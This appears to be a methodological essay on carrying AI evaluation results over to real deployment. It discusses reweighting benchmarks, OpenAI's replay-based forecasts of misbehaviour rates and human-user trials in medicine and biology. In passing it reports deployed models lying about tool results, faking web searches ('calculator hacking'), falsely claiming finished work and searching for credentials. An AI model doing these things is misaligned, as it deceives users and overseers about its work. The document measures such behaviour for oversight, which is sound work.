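Evaluators can set a much lower upper limit if they know where the harm can occur. Suppose only conversations about medication can produce one kind of dangerous advice, and these make up 1% of traffic. If 1,000 representative prompts about medication produce no such advice, the overall rate is at most about 0.3% × 1% = 0.003%, or 300 cases in ten million. This limit holds only if the other 99% of conversations produce no such advice, so evaluators should test some of those too.

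### Evidence that cannot settle the decision

Reweighting doesn't help if the test measured the wrong thing. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, treat a benchmark as incomplete for a decision if two candidates with identical benchmark results could require different decisions. No further analysis of the same results can fix this. For example, if two assistants both close 90% of test chats, the shop can't tell from that figure which one gives more customers the right remedy.

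Using an artificial dataset, Mansouri and Arai calculated prediction intervals for the quantity a benchmark measured. The intervals were designed to contain the true value 95% of the time, and they did so 94.98% of the time. However, they contained the true value of a different quantity that mattered in deployment only 10.07% of the time.

Their real examples come from chemistry and materials science. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, they grouped compounds with identical results on seven tests and looked at an eighth. 97.9% of the groups were mixed, meaning their compounds had different results on the eighth test. Predicting the majority result in each group was still wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, because one exception is enough to make a group mixed.

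The problem was more serious in JARVIS, a collection of data on materials. Predictions of one property, formation energy, led to wrong decisions about another, the band gap, for 20.3% of candidates. Mansouri and Arai cut this to 0.128% by using the benchmark to decide only the clear cases and measuring the band gap for the rest. But only 2.46% of cases were clear, so nearly all the improvement came from measuring the band gap. By their calculation, this approach was worthwhile if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

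For an AI system, the corresponding measurement is a small trial that records the outcome named in the target claim. If a shop can run 200 real chats under supervision, it may learn more from them than from any adjustment of a score for closed chats.

### Finding the deployment mix

The formula requires the share of each kind of case in deployment, which benchmarks seldom provide. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate change benchmarks with what people ask. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

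The best source is a random sample of the requests the system will handle. The furniture shop can already draw one from its past chats with staff. Two people can sort the sample by the same written rules they use for the test items, without knowing which items the assistant passed.

The sample has to be fairly large. In a sample of 200 requests, half of them hard, the margin of error on the share of hard requests is about 7 percentage points. In the coding example, moving 7% of tasks from easy to hard lowers the estimate by 7% × (90% − 20%), or about 5 points. With 1,000 requests, the margin falls to about 3 points and the effect on the estimate to about 2.

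Privacy may prevent people from reading conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which a model groups conversations by topic and reports only the totals. When it was run on a million conversations with Claude, the most common uses were coding, writing and research. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex each task was. The answers could give a rough estimate of how tasks are split by difficulty, though an assessor should check some of them by hand.

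Someone without access to logs can start from published figures but should note their date and source. Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of usage on Claude.ai in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the share had been 24% three months earlier. Coding was also moving from the site to the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic published separate monthly figures for the site and the API in June 2026, which is useful because an average over both would not accurately describe either one.

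A new product has no past requests from which to estimate the share of each kind of request. A short pilot with real users is a safer way to estimate these shares than having a language model play the users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour. Simulated users can still help a team think of kinds of request it has missed.

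Even if the task mix is accurate at first, the system itself can change it. People who find that an assistant handles easy jobs well may start giving it harder ones. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks, although they were also more likely to get a successful response. A mix from the first week may therefore be wrong by the sixth month, so the assessor should also calculate the estimate for a plausible later mix.

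Some critics doubt that a general chatbot has a deployment mix. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that probabilities can be defined over all possible inputs without being a justified model of use, because inputs depend on users' choices, the interface and the model's own replies. It accepts that a workflow with a limited scope may have a defensible mix. The furniture shop's chats about deliveries, returns and damaged goods are a good candidate.

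The objection is strong against any single figure for "real use" of a general chatbot, but weaker against an estimate for a named group of users in a named month, which an assessor can base on a sample. Where even that estimate is impossible, the assessor can publish the rate for each kind of case and the point at which the conclusion would change. For example, if medium tasks stay at 30% of the total, the coding assistant completes more than half of all tasks as long as hard ones make up less than about 44%. Readers who know their own work can then judge whether their share of hard tasks is below that threshold.

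## Checking estimates against real traffic

The surest check on a deployment estimate is to release the system and count what happens. In the most direct comparison for safety results, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with rates in real conversations.

Their method, Deployment Simulation, avoids the need for reweighting by testing the new model on a random sample of real conversations.

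### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers take five steps:

1. They choose user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. They have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in a set-up that imitates the real product.
3. They run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
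4. They add any important new kinds to their list of categories, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and count. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After the release, they apply the same grader to real GPT-5.4 conversations. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast came.

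The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern unsafe content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

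The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but they came too late to inform the release decision. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Both corrections made their method look worse by comparison, which is some evidence against selective reporting.

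### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "Challenging Prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Models fail far more often on these than in ordinary use, but the results might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of unsafe content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

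Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. In the other four, from GPT-5.4, simulation was right every time and Challenging Prompts was right twice. Three of Challenging Prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. Without extremism, and counting changes of every size, simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Small changes are harder to predict and matter less, but simulation's advantage is clearly smaller than the 13-case comparison suggests.

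The table gives forecasts for seven of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, including the best and worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
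| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, because the forecast rests on about three cases in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

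Most forecasts were much better than that. By the published rates, 15 of the 20 were within a factor of two of the outcome, and four more were within a factor of four. The five that missed by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The comparison with assuming no change

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than what people could have guessed without it. The simplest guess is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. In the preregistered comparison, simulation showed no advantage over this guess (p = 0.66).

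The comparison scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. For a forecast p and a real rate q, the score is

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. Missing by a given factor costs more in common categories than in rare ones. Forecasting half the real rate, for example, costs about 30 times as much when the real rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 10. A few categories therefore dominated the average. Simulation did much better than the no-change guess on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these nearly cancelled out. The miss on calculator hacking accounts for most of what remained. With so few categories deciding the result, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage, but it certainly doesn't demonstrate one.

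Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. But some categories are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible guess will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

Simulation came closer than the no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most. However, dividing the categories this way favours simulation, because the no-change guess is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

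The evidence against Challenging Prompts as a source of forecasts is somewhat stronger. Simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), though the researchers say this result is not confirmatory because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. The Challenging Prompts forecasts were also weak. The researchers converted failure rates on difficult prompts into rates in real use by fitting a separate line for each category to just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

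The search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, in a retrospective test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have learned of it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that it does.

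### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, this time replaying conversations people had with GPT-5.4 itself.

| Source of error | Comparison that isolates it | Transport assumption that fails |
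|---|---|---|
| Different conversations | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The sample has the same mix of cases as deployment |
| Different environment | GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its real replies | Testing and deployment involve the same system, including its tools |

The two errors multiply. If the change in conversations makes a forecast too low by a factor of two and the environment makes it too low by a factor of three, the forecast is too low by a factor of six. If one error makes the forecast too low and the other makes it too high, they offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are present.

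The environment caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Web searches are also hard to reproduce because the pages change.

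This is somewhat encouraging for transport. Reweighting can't correct for a difference in the system, but engineers can look for one before a release, by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its real replies, and then fix it. A change in conversations is harder to deal with in advance because nobody has seen what people will ask the new model. The change was modest here, but the GPT-5 models are similar to one another. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model that lets people do something quite new.

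Rates also drifted while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled from long periods and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been a better choice. The drift is also a good reason to specify a period in a target claim.

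### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may take hundreds of actions that read or change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. To measure realism, they showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no special help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Replaying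 GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

That last check is easier than a real forecast because the same model will often take similar steps when it repeats a task, so the simulator can copy the original responses. A new model may take different steps, and the original responses are then less useful.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write a new last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

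The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in ChatGPT. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but often can't show whether a rate has doubled.

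In the main study, which covered three models, forecasts based on OpenAI's recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Sheahan and Carroll found that, across the misalignment categories, estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader had the reasoning and 4.0 when it didn't. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning.

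The forecasts were worst for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, since those eight include all six agent-related ones. The two figures presumably average the errors in different ways, so the safest conclusion is only that the agent-related errors were much larger. Short chats from 2023 contain little of the tool use in which such failures arise, and a larger sample of the same conversations wouldn't fix this lack of overlap.

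Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, which ranked them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). But the researchers had no real traffic from the other three developers, so the agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts behaviour in use. Another limitation is that the grader was an OpenAI model, though a second OpenAI grader gave nearly the same order.

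### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind when it releases a model, but it has published less about how accurate they were. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated rates of unsafe content and deception, called the method experimental and warned that some estimates were significantly biased. The estimates cover the model without its filters and other safeguards, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations.

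Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledged that nobody could fairly check those GPT-5.5 forecasts against the newer measurements because the simulation had changed too much. For example, the GPT-5.5 card forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and the GPT-5.6 card about 9, but this doesn't show that the newer model is six times better. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation and grader until it has checked the forecast.

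The GPT-5.6 card handles errors in the environment better because it compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, not its real rate. If the simulation halves every rate, a real rise from 20 to 40 appears as a rise from 10 to 20, and the forecast of a doubling is still right. This comparison fails if the simulation distorts the two models' rates by different factors. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misalignment. The errors in several misalignment categories were too large to be chance.

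OpenAI used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It used a lenient significance test, with a false positive rate of up to 10%, and did not correct for the number of categories. In 20 comparisons, chance alone could produce about two false positives.

OpenAI forecast more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 when used as coding agents, and reports that monitoring of its staff's real use showed a rise of similar size. This is a useful check, but OpenAI gives no figures for the monitoring. Some of the replayed tasks also came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage that a forecast of public use would lack.

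The safety and alignment chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, forecast behaviour only for internal coding work. OpenAI reported there that serious flags fell by 53%, from 73 to 34 in 54,218 tasks. That fall is too large to be chance, but within the total, flags for searching for credentials became more common. OpenAI describes these results as evidence about internal use more than about customers.

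### What an accurate forecast leaves open

The same grader produced the forecasts and the "real" rates, so close agreement doesn't show that either figure is correct. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are truly deceptive, and the grader catches them all but also flags 20 honest ones. Both the forecast and the later measurement will be about 30, so the forecast will look accurate. If true deception then doubles, the measured rate rises only from 30 to 40, so an assessor also needs the grader's error rates. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts produces too many false flags.

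The results also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers left out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. They studied only model versions that reason before answering. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects. Because the forecasts and outcomes have the same exclusions, comparing them can't show whether the excluded conversations differ from the rest.

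Each replay covers a single reply, but in real use a poor reply changes what the user writes next, and some harms build up over many exchanges. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. One might expect the limitation to matter for emotional reliance. The forecast for that category was too low by a factor of three, but the error may have had other causes.

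A random sample of this size is too small to measure rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so evaluators still need tests that deliberately provoke rarer failures.

The forecasts also predict how often violations occur, not how much harm they cause. Mild and severe violations count the same within a category, and a flagged reply may never have influenced anyone.

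All these comparisons with real traffic come from one developer, whose staff designed the method, ran the graders and held the data. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Such tests would help show whether the results depend on something particular to ChatGPT, especially since WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

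An assessor should ask when the developer finalised such a forecast, how well the simulation reproduced the old model's real behaviour, and whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. If the developer has published no such checks, then judging by the record for GPT-5.4, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could be compatible with a real rate of about 5 to 40, with a small chance of a far higher one.

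The furniture shop could try the method on a small scale by taking 500 past chats, cutting each one at a random customer message, and having the assistant write the next reply using the order records as they stood that day. Staff could grade those replies, then grade 500 real ones from the assistant's first weeks by the same rules. This would show how well a replay predicts the quality of single replies. It wouldn't show how many customers write again within seven days, because the customers in the old chats can't respond to the new replies.

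## Checking results when people use the answers

Reweighting and Deployment Simulation both estimate how good a system's answers will be. Many target claims are instead about what happens to the people who use the answers, such as that patients will recognise what is wrong with them, students will learn more, or customers will get the right refund. These results also depend on what people choose to tell the system and what they do with its reply. A test that supplies a complete question and grades the answer doesn't measure either of these.

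Suppose patients ask a chatbot what might be causing their symptoms. Let s be the share of conversations in which the chatbot names a correct condition, u the share of those patients who accept it, and v the share of the remaining patients who name a correct condition anyway. Then

share of patients who are right = s × u + (1 − s) × v.

A chatbot that scores 95% on complete descriptions written by doctors may leave far fewer than 95% of patients with the right idea. Real patients leave things out, so the chatbot might name the correct condition for only 70% of them (s). If half of the patients who hear the correct condition accept it (u), and 10% of the others are right anyway (v), then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38% of patients end up with the right idea. An assessor can reweight the 95% score to match the real mix of illnesses, but can't estimate u or v this way, because the test involved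 no patients.

### What health benchmarks contain

Health benchmarks also have an unusual mix of questions, which reweighting can partly correct. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks and compared them with US national figures on visits to doctors' offices.

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of doctor visits |
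|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Less than 11% of the questions mentioned children or people over 65. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%, although patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain such documents. Less than 0.7% concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts, only nine came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot.

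A language model classified the questions, but two doctors who checked a sample of 80 found 97% of its labels reasonable. The comparison with doctor visits is less reliable, because people may ask a chatbot about things they would never book an appointment for. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little or no evidence about the neglected kinds of question, not that models do worse on them.

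An assessor who accepted doctor visits as the target could give each question about chronic disease roughly seven times its usual weight. Reweighting would not help with suicidal thoughts, because only nine questions were about them. Since 91.9% of all the questions were single messages, even a perfectly reweighted score would be weak evidence of what happens in a back-and-forth conversation between a patient and a chatbot.

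### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between a model's performance alone and its performance with users. The trial, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

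The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as participants with models, but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. For example, if a third of the participants with models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

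The transcripts show several points where communication between users and models failed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across all conversations, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, well below their scores on the full scenarios.

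Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. Even if every correct final answer came from the model, at most about half of the users who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer (34.5 / 66 ≈ 52%). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

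The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Raman and colleagues broke down the Oxford results and put the models' accuracy in conversations with real users at 64%. A benchmark made from those conversations would have been much more realistic than the original test, but its score would still have been almost twice the users' success rate.

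Participants in the trial were not ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read about them, but may also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios mostly described common conditions, so a search engine may have helped the control group more than it would with rare ones.

The models were also old by the time the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Newer models do well on similar tests with different questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency for 77.3% of respiratory questions. That study had no users either, so it can't show whether patients would now make better decisions. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms and explain its advice more clearly, which would raise both s and u. The Oxford figures are evidence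 only about the three models in the trial.

### Simulated users and real ones

Trials with people are slow, so evaluators often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real people.

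An evaluator could correct for this if the simulation showed which scenarios were hard, but for naming conditions it did not. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that real accuracy rose by ten points with each ten-point rise in simulated accuracy. The coefficients for the three models were between −0.17 and −0.01. The coefficients for choosing an action were somewhat better, at 0.20 to 0.33, but all six estimates had wide margins of error. Simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

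Studies of customer service have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

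The error can also make scores too low. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The furniture shop therefore can't correct a score from simulated customers by subtracting a fixed number of points, especially for its customers who write in Polish, whom neither study covered.

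Better simulators may reduce these errors. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes efforts to train simulators on real human conversations, because ordinary chat models write messages that are too predictable and well organised. Simulated users can already reveal obvious faults before a trial, but checking a claim about real users requires at least some real users.

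### Two biology studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models help novices with biology, and at first sight they contradict each other.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The models may have helped modestly with intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

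Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written questions and programming tasks on a computer. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than people using them. Ten people answered the written questions, alternating between using models and not, and another 47 did the programming tasks. There were many answers, but so few people answered the written questions that their individual habits may have influenced the result.

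Both results can be true because the studies measured different outcomes. A model can write most of an answer, but it can't do someone's laboratory work. Ratios can also make a gain look larger than it is. If accuracy rises from 5% to 21%, people are about four times as accurate but still wrong 79% of the time.

Help with one part of a long job also has a limited effect on how many people finish. Suppose a job has three stages, and of the novices who reach each stage, 60% complete the first, 40% the second and 30% the third. Then 7.2% finish the job. If a model raises the first figure to 75% and leaves the others unchanged, 9.0% finish. In groups the size of those in the laboratory trial, that would mean between five and six finishers without the model and about seven with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

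The same problem limits what the laboratory trial can show. The completion rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval (0.74 to 2.62) that also includes no effect.

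The trial did rule out very large benefits under its conditions. Four of the 77 people with models finished, so the plausible completion rate for that group is about 2% to 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a completion rate of 12% for people with only the internet and 27% for people with models. The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. So even specialists can't reliably use what they know about a model to predict how its users will do.

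The trial is weaker evidence for a claim about the most a determined person could achieve, because it measured what typical novices did in eight weeks with the models available that summer. In an essay published by METR, one of the researchers who ran the trial warns that such trials may underestimate real effects, because participants can be slow to learn to use a model well and other people may later build tools that make it more useful.

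### Trials in which people benefited

Several trials have found clear benefits when people use AI. One of the largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), studied 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later, then compared results on exams taken without AI.

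The tools raised exam results by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of students and 0.26 in the analysis of classes. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th to 63rd percentile. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.06 to 0.59 and 0.02 to 0.51), so the true benefit could be much smaller. Earlier trials had found that generic chatbots harmed students' learning. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, but their trial had no generic chatbot group and was too small to show which designs worked best.

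Trained users can also gain a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to work with or without a model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. These students already knew which symptoms matter and could judge the model's suggestions, which may be why they did so much better than the public in the Oxford trial.

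Trials in which people with a model beat the model alone are harder to find. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the most recent, from 2026, doctors who worked with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. Whether an assessor should call this a success depends on the comparison in the target claim. A hospital that will keep its doctors in charge wants to know whether they do better with the model than without it, and in this trial they did.

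Trials with people can also remain informative after a benchmark has become too easy. After agents had largely solved CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published computational analyses, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reported a small randomised study of people doing such work on 20 papers. People working with agents finished faster. However, the study had only five participants, all of them co-authors who knew the hoped-for result, and nobody could check whether the finished reproductions were correct.

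How a company builds a product around a model can matter as much as the model. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared two chatbots that used the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a benchmark score for the model would have been the same for both. One chatbot had minimal instructions, while the other led patients through a series of steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Of the patients who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the guided version, compared with 57.0% after using the plain one.

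In that trial, run by Google, researchers randomly assigned 5,960 people but analysed only 802, because most never started a conversation or did not discuss their health. Patients completed the survey after just 460 of the 866 conversations. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either version was better than preparing alone.

### Opinions and outcomes

Users' and experts' opinions about whether a system helped are much easier to collect than outcomes, but the two groups can disagree about which conversations went well even when they agree about which system is better on average. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, doctors also rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which version had produced them. Like the patients, they preferred the guided version, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients'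 reports.

Neither kind of opinion necessarily matches what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they gave.

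Raman and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2026 study of health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers thought more highly of their notes when a model had helped with them, but the model did not make the workers better at deciding which patients needed a test. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, research on whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms relies largely on what participants say they intend to do.

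Studies with real patients still need a comparison group. In October 2026, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* reported on a study at a single hospital in which doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study is useful evidence about safety under supervision, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients or their doctors made better decisions than they would have without the chatbot.

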